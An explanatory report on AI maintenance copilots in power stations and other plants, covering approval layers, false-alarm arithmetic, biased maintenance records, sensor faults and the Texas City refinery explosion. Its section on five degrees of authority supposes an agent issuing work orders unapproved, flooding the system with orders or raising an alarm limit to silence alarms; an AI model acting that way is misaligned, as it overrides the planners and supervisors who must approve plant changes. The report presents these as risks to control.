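# Safety interlocks and supervisor sign-off for AI copilots in industrial maintenance and critical infrastructure

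## From sensor reading to repair order

A maintenance copilot is an AI system that reads data from an industrial plant and recommends, drafts or issues maintenance work. Power stations, gas and water networks and factories use them to detect failing equipment early and shorten the paperwork before a repair. Some copilots contain only a statistical model of how a machine normally behaves. Newer ones add a large language model, which generates text in response to text. A few are agents, which use software tools to take steps by themselves, such as querying sensor records or creating a job in the maintenance system.

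Two safeguards much older than AI help prevent a wrong recommendation from causing an accident. A safety interlock is an automatic function that blocks an action or brings equipment to a safe state when a set condition occurs. Sign-off is the recorded approval by which a named person takes responsibility for a job or change. How much protection each must provide depends on what the copilot is allowed to do and where it acts between the sensor and the repair.

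### A worn bearing, step by step

A hypothetical steam power station has two boiler feed pumps, A and B. A feed pump forces water into the boiler against the pressure of the steam, and a boiler that loses its water has to shut down within minutes. Pump A runs while pump B stands by, ready to start automatically if A stops. One of pump A's bearings has begun to wear, and the pump shakes a little more each week.

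A sensor on the pump's bearing housing measures vibration as a speed, in millimetres per second. The reading stayed near 2.1 for months but has climbed to 3.3 over the last twenty days. A local controller, a small industrial computer beside the pump, compares every reading with a fixed limit and raises an alarm at 5.0. A separate protection device, the interlock, trips the pump (shuts it down) at 7.5. The control room operator's screen shows the 3.3 among several hundred other values. Because no alarm has sounded, an operator with a full shift has no reason to examine it.

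The plant's data archive, which engineers call a historian, stores the readings. A predictive maintenance model uses them to estimate whether, or when, a machine will fail. It compares the vibration with the normal value for that load, speed and water temperature, and flags the difference. A crude forecast simply extends the trend. A rise of 1.2 in twenty days is 0.06 a day, and the alarm limit is 1.7 above the present reading, so the alarm would come in about 28 days and the trip in 70. Bearing damage tends to speed up as it grows, so both will probably come sooner. Four weeks is still useful notice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, includes a similar fictional case in which the goal for an industrial generator's AI system is 30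 days' warning.

A language-model agent then receives the flag, searches old repair records and the pump manual, and checks the parts store. It reports in a few sentences that the bearing is probably worn and should be replaced within three weeks, that a spare is in stock, and that the job needs eight hours' work. It then fills in a draft work order, the record that authorises and describes a maintenance job.

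The planner turns the draft into a job with parts, labour and a date, and must choose a day when pump B is fit to run. The maintenance supervisor, who is responsible for the work, approves the job or sends it back. The job then needs a permit to work from the permit issuer, because opening a feed pump is hazardous. The water inside is hot and under high pressure, and the motor could start without warning. The permit is a formal authorisation that states the hazards, isolations and limits of the job. For pump A, the isolations include locking off the motor's electrical supply, locking shut the valves on both sides, and draining the casing. The technician tests that no power is reaching the motor, replaces the bearing and records what was wrong with the old one. That record goes back into the archive, and engineers may later use it to train the model.

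A real station runs hundreds of such jobs at once. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reports that a nuclear plant handles thousands of work requests a year, all through a heavily proceduralised process. The requests come from unexpected events, upgrades, and periodic preventive work such as inspections. A good forecast lets a planner schedule the repair of a fault like the feed pump's, which would otherwise be an unexpected event. In the trade magazine POWER, Bradley Fox, whose company Nuclearn AI sells AI systems to nuclear plants, gives a figure of 5,000 to 7,000 equipment issue tickets per reactor per year, or roughly 14 to 19 a day. Fox has a product to sell, but the number helps explain why nuclear utilities, which began with software that predicts equipment failures, later added software that sorts tickets.

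### The layers of a plant network

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to divide a plant's networks into levels, with the machinery at the bottom and the company's business systems at the top. The table shows where the feed pump fits in the model and which uses of AI CISA lists for each level.

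| Level | What it contains | In the feed-pump case | Usual or possible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Vibration sensor, pump motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | Automatic regulation of one process | Controller with the alarm limit of 5.0 | Small pre-trained models, on some modern controllers |
| 2, local supervisory | Control-room screens and systems | Operator's display | Predictive models that give early warning of anomalies |
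| 3, site-wide supervisory | Data archive, production systems | Historian with months of readings | Predictive maintenance models, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Corporate IT | Work orders, manuals, parts store | Language models and agents |

Predictive models usually sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from below. They are split this way because predictive models need vibration readings, which originate at the lower levels, while language models need manuals and repair histories, which originate at the upper levels. The split also helps protect the pump, because a language model on the business network doesn't need a connection to it. CISA prefers that the plant push data out and that the AI system have no lasting access to the plant.

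Suppliers are making that arrangement somewhat harder to maintain. CISA notes that makers of plant equipment increasingly build AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to function. The network plan also covers only data sent over the network, but a work order that an agent drafts at level 4 still reaches level 0 when a technician carries it there.

### Five degrees of authority

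A copilot's permissions matter more than its underlying model. It can be authorized to read data, make recommendations, draft work orders, issue them, or change control settings.

A copilot with read access alone cannot control any equipment in the plant, but its data and network connection still create risks. CISA counts network diagrams, asset inventories and safety-related information among the data most valuable to attackers. A connection built for reading can also let attackers in if it accepts traffic from outside. Too much data collection can burden the network; the fictional generator case limits it to 80% of the bandwidth.

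A copilot with no access to the controls can still lead to injury, because people act on its recommendations. Suppose the copilot attributes the feed pump's vibration to a change in load and advises leaving the bearing until the summer shutdown. The planner moves the job, the bearing fails in week six, and the station depends on the vibration trip and on pump B. Or suppose a technician asks which breaker supplies pump A and the copilot names pump B's breaker. The technician locks off pump B and goes to open pump A, whose motor is still live. The test for a dead motor should catch the mistake, but it is now the last barrier instead of one of several. Advice to do unnecessary work wastes money and sometimes adds risk. CISA's example includes premature replacement of equipment, and every needless opening of a sound pump exposes a crew to hazardous work.

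Neglected repairs are hard to guard against because approval steps apply only to proposals. If the copilot recommends nothing, the planner and supervisor receive no document to approve or refuse.

A draft work order contains the same kind of advice in a more finished form. When the copilot answers a question in a chat window, the planner still has to write the order and may notice a wrong pump number while doing so. In a draft, the copilot has already filled in the pump number and the list of isolations, so a wrong number or a missing valve is easier to overlook. The draft has no effect until somebody approves it, so the harm from an error depends on how closely that person reads it.

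If the agent issues the order itself, parts leave the store and a crew is scheduled before anyone has judged whether the job makes sense. An order to open pump A while pump B is already dismantled would, if carried out, take the boiler out of service. An agent could also issue two hundred minor orders overnight and bury the urgent one. The first person to look at the job is then the permit issuer, whose task is to make the work safe rather than to ask whether it is needed.

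Giving the agent authority over control settings removes the delay. The agent might raise the vibration alarm limit from 5.0 to 9.0 to silence what it has classed as a false alarm, or it might slow or stop the pump. CISA distinguishes "passive" AI systems, whose recommendations a plant can feed into its existing process for approving changes, from "active" ones, which directly influence control. It advises caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. In that case, the interlock protects the boiler, provided that the agent cannot change the interlock's own settings.

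These five form a scale of how many people must miss a mistake before it reaches the machine, not of how severe the mistake is. A false answer about a breaker can kill a person, while a changed pump speed may only waste fuel. In the invented station, a bad recommendation has to get past the planner, the supervisor, the permit issuer and the technician. A bad draft has to get past the same four people, but the planner now reads it instead of writing it. Only two of them can catch a mistake in a work order that the agent issues, and none can catch a bad setting change before it reaches the machine.

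### How far utilities had gone by 2026

Predicting equipment failures from sensor data is common practice. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 53% of utilities in its survey use predictive maintenance and asset monitoring tools. Deloitte found that 35% to 52% of respondents had deployed AI for infrastructure maintenance, depending on the use. It surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*. Both firms advise companies on such investments, and neither survey shows how many machines the tools cover. But the two surveys roughly agree, and Fox dates the nuclear industry's work on failure prediction back 20 to 25 years.

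Results from named plants are rarer. Maxim Ananyev of RUSAL's engineering centre presented figures for the Bratsk hydropower station in Siberia at a forum in Irkutsk, the news site SIA.ru reported. Between 2023 and 2025, the station's staff used a predictive system that compares each machine with a digital model of its normal state. They found 46 deviations of varying seriousness and, by Ananyev's account, avoided eight emergency stops of generating units. The system also gave 14 warnings that equipment was running in unfavourable conditions. Crews fixed the faults during scheduled repairs, so people decided how to act on the system's advice, much as with the feed pump's forecast.

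These figures come from the operator, part of the En+ group, which is extending the system to all its stations on the Angara river and plans to finish in 2027. Unlike the count of 46 deviations, the figure of eight avoided stops depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the warnings, and SIA.ru does not explain how the engineers reached it. SIA.ru also does not report how many false alarms the system raised or how many faults it missed, so its benefits cannot be weighed against its drawbacks.

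The Florida utility group NextEra uses AI on a larger scale, for scheduling. According to PYMNTS's *NextEra’s AI Saves Florida Customers $20 Million*, the company's platform coordinates six functions across Florida Power & Light's generating fleet and helps decide which plants to run and which to shut down for repairs. The $20 million saving is again the company's own figure.

Language models are used in maintenance mainly to read and sort documents. Fox told the CERAWeek energy conference in March 2026 that almost every US nuclear utility, and the whole Canadian fleet, uses some form of AI to take in, classify and route issue tickets; a chart from his company puts the figure at about 80% of North American operators. Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the south-eastern United States, has an agent that searches past operating experience and helps maintenance teams prepare work packages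 and trace faults, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon offered an assistant named NIVA to the whole US nuclear fleet. NIVA answers questions about regulations, industry guidance and operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) adds that it also draws on proprietary operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. A troubleshooting assistant, the tool closest to the feed-pump agent, was still in development at the launch.

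Suppliers recommend that plants start by using AI only for advice. At CERAWeek, Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial control systems, said the AI system should first run in an "open loop", where engineers and operators review and validate each recommendation. Staff then hand over control one loop at a time as they come to trust the system. Wafi argues for starting because he expects about 40% of plant operators to retire by the end of the decade and take their knowledge of the machines with them. Cody Falcon of ABB, another control-system maker, said in POWER that about 80% of ABB's clients are at level one or two on the company's scale of plant automation, which runs from zero, full manual control, to five, where a plant runs with nobody present. "Very, very few" are attempting levels four and five.

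Falcon holds that the technology is ready and the obstacle is trust. The December 2025 guidance, however, states that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. For a plant deciding what to do next, a year of good recommendations is a reason to close the loop if trust is all that is missing, but if reliability is in doubt, it shows only how the system performed under that year's conditions, with people correcting it.

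Operators outside the supplier's hall have mostly kept people in charge. California ISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot at the state's grid operator in which AI makes suggestions and human operators make the final decision. In Finland, the IT supplier Advania surveyed the market for industrial data networks. The Finnish electronics magazine ETN reported that companies let AI help with monitoring, fault-finding and planning changes, but want people to decide. Advania's Timo Lindfors knew of no Finnish OT site where AI changes the network without human approval. His evidence concerns the networks that connect plant equipment, not the pumps and turbines themselves, though a bad network change can also halt production or create a hazard. Some critical sites already require a second expert to check changes that a human specialist proposes. Lindfors wants equivalent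 control over AI, and a plan prepared in advance for undoing each change.

By contrast, an S&P Global survey found that 27% of energy and utility companies say they have integrated agentic AI across their organisation, compared with 18% of companies in all sectors. A further 33% of energy and utility companies have it in particular departments or projects. About a quarter of the AI projects that these companies funded in the previous twelve months aimed for full autonomy. The 27% can include companies with agents in billing or customer service, and the project figure measures aims, which ABB's clients have so far rarely carried out in plant control. In a maintenance project that aimed for full autonomy, the agent would issue the feed pump's work order, and the planner and supervisor would learn of the job only after the crew had a date for it.

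## False alarms, missed faults and misleading maintenance records

The work order for pump A and every later approval depended on a flag from a predictive maintenance model. Such a model can flag a healthy machine or miss a failing one. Both errors are hard for plants to count because timely repairs change the records that would reveal them.

### Detecting, naming and dating a fault

Anomaly detection, the method that flagged pump A, looks for departures from a machine's normal behaviour. It needs readings from a healthy period but no examples of failure. A flag means something has changed, and the cause may be a worn bearing, a new way of running the plant or a broken sensor. The method misses faults that were there from the start, because the model has learned them as normal. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues, 2025)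 gives an example from the units that pass heat from a city's hot-water pipes to a building. If the installer put the outdoor temperature sensor in the wrong place, the readings never depart from their usual pattern, so there is no alarm.

Failure classification identifies the type of fault, and its typical error is choosing the wrong type. Faults inside an oil-filled power transformer release gases into the oil, and engineers infer the fault from the mixture. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Optimized Fuzzy Logic Approach with the IEEE Key Gas Method*, report that the standard method performs poorly on ambiguous samples. They combine it with fuzzy logic, which lets a sample belong partly to several categories. When a fault is misclassified, the wrong crew can be sent with the wrong parts. *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (2025) lists extra trips and longer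 outages among the consequences.

*SurvCF(t)* (2026) defines remaining-life prediction as estimating how long a machine can run before it reaches a failure threshold or needs maintenance. The 28-day figure for pump A to reach its alarm limit was a crude estimate of this kind. The plant throws away a bearing with months of use left if the estimate is too short, and the bearing fails before the crew arrives if it is too long.

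### Why most alarms can be false

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on healthy machines that produce an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real faults. Precision matters most to the planner, who sees only the alarms.

Suppose a model checks 500 machines once a day for 30 days, making 15,000 checks, and five faults develop in that time. With a sensitivity of 90%, the model detects 4.5 of them on average. Nearly all the checks are on healthy machines, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces about 75 false alarms. Precision is 4.5 divided by 79.5, or just under 6%, which means that about 17 of every 18 alarms that reach the planner are false.

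Because faults are so rare, precision depends mainly on how often the model raises alarms on healthy machines. Increasing sensitivity to 100% would produce five true alarms against the same 75 false ones, and precision would still be only about 6%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% instead would leave 7.5 false alarms and raise precision to about 38%.

Overall accuracy is misleading when faults are this rare. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first model as about 99.5% accurate, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.97% of the same checks.

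For simplicity, the example treats every check as independent, but a machine with an odd, harmless vibration may trigger a false alarm day after day. The 75 false alarms might then come from ten machines, and a planner could deal with them faster.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

Most models produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) compares two common ways of choosing a limit for pump vibration. The field engineers' fixed limit of 5.0 millimetres per second, the same as pump A's alarm limit, flagged no readings. A limit of 1.64, set so that 95% of the recorded readings fell below it, flagged 37. A limit set this way will flag about one reading in twenty from any pump, whether sound or failing.

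Neither limit accounts for the cost of an error. Suppose a needless repair costs N, and missing a fault costs M more than repairing it in time. If p is the chance that a flagged machine really is failing, a repair saves pM on average and wastes (1 − p)N. The repair is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)N, or p > N/(N + M). With invented costs of €5,000 for a needless repair and an extra €95,000 for a missed fault, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of being true.

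The table applies these costs to the 500 machines. The loose setting is the model above, with a 0.5% false-alarm rate. The strict setting cuts that rate to 0.05% but detects only three of the five faults, because a higher threshold usually removes some true alarms along with the false ones.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, of 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| False alarms | 75 | 7.5 |
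| Needless repairs | €375,000 | €37,500 |
| Missed faults, at €95,000 each | €47,500 | €190,000 |
| Total | €422,500 | €227,500 |
| Total if a missed fault costs €1 million | €875,000 | €2,037,500 |

With no alarms, five missed faults would cost €475,000, so the loose setting saves a little and the strict one saves far more. Moving from strict to loose finds 1.5 more faults but adds 67.5 false alarms, so each extra alarm has only a 2% chance of being true, well below the 5% that would justify a repair. The loose setting becomes cheaper once a missed fault costs more than €225,000. A single threshold for a whole plant will therefore be wrong for either the boiler feed pumps or the office ventilation fans.

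A cheap check before the repair also changes the result. If a technician with a hand-held vibration meter can dismiss a false alarm for €200, the loose setting costs about €62,500 and the strict one €191,500.

An average cost represents rare, dangerous failures poorly. Suppose one missed fault in 1,000 bursts a casing and kills someone, and the plant counts that as a €10 million cost. The average cost of a missed fault rises only from €95,000 to €105,000, and the threshold for a repair falls only from 5% to about 4.5%. The plant also can't check the one-in-1,000 figure, because it misses about six faults a year on the loose setting and would need more than 160 years to observe 1,000 of them. It is sounder to separate the failures that can injure people before averaging costs, and to set a limit on those failures that savings elsewhere cannot offset.

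False alarms create hazards of their own, so lowering every alarm threshold is not a safe way to avoid missed faults. CISA warns that alarm errors from AI could cause safety incidents as well as unnecessary downtime. Maintenance can also damage a machine. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) cites earlier work that classifies repairs by their effect, from those that leave a machine as good as new to those that make it fail.

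### How repairs distort the records

A plant estimates p from what happened after earlier alarms, but timely repairs distort the estimate by preventing the failures that would have confirmed those alarms. If five of the 500 machines developed faults, a perfect detector would raise exactly five alarms. If crews then repaired all five machines in time, an analyst who counted an alarm as true only when a failure followed would calculate a precision of zero. Had the planner ignored two of the alarms, those two machines would have broken down and the calculated precision would have been 40%.

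A model trained on such records wrongly learns to treat this vibration pattern as harmless, because the archive holds readings from five worn machines and shows no failure after them.

The same gap can make a useless detector look effective. If five random alarms send crews to five sound machines, no failures follow, and the supplier can claim five avoided breakdowns. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* attributes this problem to a general limit on what a plant can observe. The plant sees only the outcome of the maintenance each machine received, not what more or less maintenance would have produced. This limit also applies to the eight avoided stops at Bratsk.

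The technician's notes on the old bearing can help show whether the alarm was correct, since pitted metal supports it and a clean surface counts against it. An entry that reads only "bearing replaced" doesn't help. Even if the bearing was worn, it may be impossible to tell whether it would have failed in three weeks or lasted until the summer shutdown.

Early replacement also hides how long parts last. Suppose ten bearings enter service together, three fail, at four, seven and ten months, and the plant replaces the other seven at twelve months. The three known lifetimes average seven months, but most of the bearings lasted at least twelve. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains that estimating lifetimes only from parts that failed biases the estimate downward and leads to replacing parts too often. The paper uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each part as a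 survivor for as long as it was observed. At each failure, the method multiplies the previous survival estimate by the share of running parts that did not fail. Here that gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8, or 70% still running after ten months.

The correction for parts removed before they fail assumes that the plant removed them for reasons unrelated to their condition. That is true when the plant replaces parts on a fixed date, but not when it replaces them after an alarm. The parts removed early are then those closest to failure, so the estimated life comes out too long. A plant that adopts predictive maintenance therefore weakens the data it needs to predict remaining life. According to *SurvCF(t)*, most datasets already contain few machines run to failure.

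Dates and categories in maintenance records add further errors. *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating* (Bugajski, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) uses 807 fault reports from the Danish city of Aalborg, each dated by the customer's call, although the fault began days or weeks earlier. If an analyst labels the month before the call "faulty", the label also covers healthy running, but if the analyst labels it "normal", the model learns to treat early signs of the fault as healthy. Some faults never prompt a call, so a correct alarm about one of them looks false.

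Job category names can also mislead. In a five-year maintenance report on one municipal wastewater pump station, planned corrective work made up 61.2% of costs, unplanned corrective work 34.3% and preventive work 4.4%, according to *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations*. "Planned" meant that the crew came by appointment after the equipment had already failed. An analyst who assumed that planned jobs prevented failures would misclassify almost two-thirds of the station's spending on failures.

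Even data assumed to be healthy may contain abnormal readings. *Clustering algorithms for multivariate wind farm SCADA data filtering* (2026) describes turbine records full of outliers and unusual operating modes, which are typically unlabelled. Cleaning the records by hand takes a lot of time on a large wind farm, but a detector trained on the raw records classifies those anomalies as normal.

### Detection on working equipment

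Studies that count false alarms on real equipment are scarce. *CARE to Compare* (2024) notes that many papers highlight a couple of successful cases, and it published 89 years' worth of operating data from 36 wind turbines to help fill the gap. Trade articles do the same as those papers. EC&M's *AI and Predictive Maintenance* describes a loosening cable connection that inspectors caught because its temperature was slowly rising, but gives no count of similar readings that turned out to be false alarms.

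Two recent studies of district heating give fuller figures. District heating substations contain pumps, valves and controllers, like many larger plants, but a failure there usually means a cold building rather than the loss of a boiler. Roelofs and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IEE used readings taken every ten minutes at 93 substations. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error suggests a fault.

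Isolated odd readings are common, and the network wrongly flagged about 2% of readings from normal periods, or roughly three a day at each substation. The researchers therefore added a counter that rises by one with each abnormal reading and falls by one with each normal reading. The system raises an alarm only when the counter reaches a set level, which takes at least two or three hours with their preferred model. This delay removes most false alarms and matters little when a fault develops over days.

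They tested three versions on 55 faults, mostly over the seven days before the customer's complaint, and on 65 periods without faults. They left out repeat reports, cases with too little healthy data, and faults in the building's own heating, which the substation's sensors cannot detect. The last column is calculated from their precision figures.

| What the model knows about time | Faults found | Precision | Average warning | False alarms in 65 normal periods |
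|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 97% | 2.8 days | 1 |
| Hour and weekday | 60% | 92% | 3.9 days | 3 |
| Hour, weekday and day of year | 75% | 89% | 5.1 days | 5 |

The last version appears best, but Roelofs and colleagues distrust it. Many substations had less than a year of training data, so a model that uses the date as an input may flag April readings simply because its training data included no April. In one case its anomaly count kept rising after the repair. They prefer the middle version, whose average warning of 3.9 days covers only the faults it detected. Four days is enough time to send a technician, but often not enough to get a part that isn't in stock.

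Precision would be much lower than 92% in daily use. Almost half of the test periods contained a fault, and the researchers warn that this makes precision look too high. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed how strongly such scores depend on the share of anomalies in the test data. The substations averaged 1.5 incident reports a year, so roughly one week in 35 leads up to a report. At that rate, a sensitivity of 60% and three false alarms in 65 normal weeks give a precision of about 28%. That estimate is based on only three false alarms, and the real figure could easily be half or twice as high. Roelofs and colleagues also tuned the model on the faults they used to test it, because they had too few to set some aside, so results may be worse on another network.

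They chose their settings with a score that weights precision above sensitivity, which makes sense where a missed fault leaves a flat cold until the tenant calls. The first two versions score almost the same on it, at 0.82 and 0.83. A score that favours sensitivity to the same degree is more relevant to a boiler feed pump, and on that score the two versions get about 0.56 and 0.65.

Bugajski and colleagues ranked installations for inspection instead of raising alarms. Their method searches six months of daily data for abrupt changes. Installations rank highest when water flow rose while the temperature drop between incoming and outgoing water shrank, a sign that the building is extracting less heat from each litre. Of the 25 highest-ranked cases, 24 had a reported fault, but so did 43% of all cases in that set. A subset of 965 cases from the same season, 91 of them with a reported fault,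 better represents ordinary use.

In that subset, the researchers combined their ranking with the utilities' usual check, which looks for a small temperature drop. The combination would find half of the faults in 59 inspections, compared with 77 for the usual check alone and about 480 in random order. Finding 90% would take 218 inspections, compared with 355 for the usual check alone. About three in four of the first 59 visits would find a reported fault, but over the next 159, each further fault would take more than four visits. Nobody inspected the comparison cases, so some of the visits that seem wasted might uncover real faults that no customer had reported.

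In the cases with a reported fault, the strongest rise in flow came a median of 11 days before the customer's call. The method dated this change by looking back over a window that ended at the call. A live system would give less warning because it would need some time after the change to recognise it.

Evidence on turbines is weaker. The preprint *A Real-Time IoT, LLM, AI-Supported Wind Turbine Failure Prediction System* (Saygı, Mahyanbakhshayesh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% accuracy on data from 36 turbines. Failures made up 12.8% of those data before the researchers balanced them, so a model that always predicted "normal" would have been 87.2% accurate on the original data. Accuracy reached 98% on a small prototype turbine, but an earlier model had labelled the prototype's data, so that figure measures how well the two models agree rather than how well either predicts a breakdown.

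### A scoring rule that rewards random alarms

Many published results for anomaly detectors depend on a scoring rule called point adjustment. A fault lasts for many readings, and the rule credits a detector with flagging all of them if it flags any one. The rule is partly justified; *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that one alert during a fault may be enough for a timely reaction.

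Point adjustment inflates scores because flagging one reading in a fault earns credit for every reading in it, while false alarms are still counted one by one. In a set of 60,000 readings with ten faults of 300 readings each, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging at least one reading in a given fault. Point adjustment would then credit it with about 2,850 of the 3,000 faulty readings, on average. Its false alarms would remain at 1% of the 57,000 healthy readings, or 570. Sensitivity would appear to be 95% and precision 83%, giving an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is the usual combined score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and sensitivity are high. Without the adjustment, the same random flags would score less than 0.02.

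*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) demonstrated the effect in theory and in experiments, where random scores could match the leading published methods. Adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series*, it raises the F1 score of the same set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves that the rule also ignores timing, so flagging a fault early adds no more to the sensitivity score than flagging it late. For pump A, an alarm an hour before the trip would count as much as one four weeks before.

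Researchers have since proposed several replacements for point-adjusted scores, though *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) still lists one among the widely adopted measures. In the preprint *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacements with random detectors on 250 series of readings. A random detector succeeded if it reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single run, it succeeded on at most 11% of the series under any of the new measures. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random runs, the success rate rose to 98% under one measure, affiliation-F1, but was 14% or less in nearly every case under measures built on precision. Lyu therefore recommends the precision-based measures and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made before choosing the one they report.

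By contrast, Fourure and colleagues favour the area under the ROC curve because it does not depend on how common faults are. This measure is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random healthy one. Lyu found that it rises steeply when researchers pick their best run. The two recommendations guard against different abuses, but a planner cannot work out from either measure how many false alarms to expect in a week. That number is the false-alarm rate at the threshold the plant will use, multiplied by the number of checks it makes on healthy machines each week.

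## Sensor faults, model drift and switching the model off

A false-alarm rate calculated from last year's records holds only while the sensors work and the plant runs as it did last year. When pump A's vibration reading climbs from 2.1 to 3.3 millimetres per second, the pump needs a repair if the bearing is wearing, the sensor needs replacing if it is faulty, and the model needs updating if the plant is running the pump harder than before.

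A technician can usually tell within a few minutes whether the cause is the sensor, the load or the bearing. If a hand-held meter on the bearing housing shows 2.1, the fixed sensor is wrong. If the meter also shows 3.3, she returns the pump to its old load. A drop back to 2.1 suggests that the new load caused the vibration, while a reading that stays high suggests a problem with the bearing.

The model has only the sensor readings to go on, and *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art anomaly detection could not distinguish a healthy change of operation from a failure. This is partly because load and speed act on the same machine as the fault, so their effects are mixed in the data. According to *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026), training a model to ignore operating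 conditions may therefore also distort the signs of the fault. The paper points to timing as a clue. A machine usually runs normally until a fault begins, and the fault then lasts until somebody repairs the machine or shuts it down, so vibration that comes and goes with the daily load doesn't fit the usual pattern of a fault.

### Four ways a sensor can fail

Suppose pump A's true vibration rises from 2.1 to 3.3 over twenty days, and its sensor fails at the start in one of four ways.

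| Sensor fault | What the archive shows | Likely model output | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 2.1 throughout | Healthy | The reading stays at 2.1 when the pump stops |
| Offset, 1.0 too low | A rise from 1.1 to 2.3 | An odd reading at first, then healthy | A hand-held meter shows 1.0 more |
| Noisy, from a loose cable | Jumps between 0 and 6 | Repeated false alarms | Nothing else about the pump jumps with it |
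| Missing | A gap | Depends on how the software fills the gap | Times with no reading |

A stuck sensor is the most deceptive fault because its readings can look normal. Suppose normal vibration is 1.9 at low load and 2.3 at full load, and the model flags any reading 1.0 or more above normal. A reading stuck at 2.1 is never more than 0.2 from normal, so the model will rate the pump as healthy until the bearing breaks up. Real vibration varies slightly between readings, so a simple rule can catch this fault without AI by flagging any signal that hasn't changed at all for an hour.

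If the archive software fills in missing data by repeating the last good value, the gap can look like a stuck signal. A sensor cable could then break and the archive would still show normal readings for weeks.

With an offset, the reading still climbs by 0.06 a day, so a forecast based on the slope remains somewhat useful. But the fixed alarm at 5.0 would not sound until the true vibration reached 6.0, which is much closer to the trip level. If the offset was already there when engineers trained the model, the model has learned it as normal, as with the misplaced outdoor sensors in district heating.

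### The falling level at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. No AI was involved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators overfilled a distillation tower, which separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones, while the level reading on their screen fell.

The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, up to about nine feet. During the night, an operator filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, when the true level was already 13 feet. The day shift resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

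| Time | Level shown | True level, as the Board later calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The transmitter measured the buoyancy of a metal body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered the body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, not its level. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell. The calibration sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid. In the Board's tests, a submerged transmitter in liquid as light as the tower's hot contents would read 78%, which matched the reading before the explosion. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled out of the top of the tower and opened the relief valves. Six minutes later the vapour ignited, most likely at an idling pickup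 truck.

The operator had reasons to believe the reading. In earlier startups the level had dropped as the tower warmed up, and he expected the same this time. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but operators routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about 78% but didn't, probably because its worn and misaligned parts had jammed. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had fallen. Nobody could check the level through the tower's sight glass, which had been too dirty to read for years.

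An anomaly detector fed only the level reading would probably have raised no useful alarm, because its training data would have included earlier startups in which the level was high and then fell. It might have flagged the high reading, as the first alarm did, but it could not have inferred a level of 158 feet from an instrument that measured only up to nine feet.

Flow readings would have exposed the error. At 10:10 a.m. the tower was receiving 20,000 barrels a day, enough to raise the level in a tower of that width by about 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 9:51, that rate gives about 67 feet at 11:16, which matches the Board's figure. The outflow meter was also faulty and showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the closed valve. Subtracting that false flow still gives a rise of about 30 feet an hour, while the transmitter showed a slow fall. The calculation needs no AI, but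 the control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not compare them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended this kind of comparison in 1997, after a similar accident at Milford Haven.

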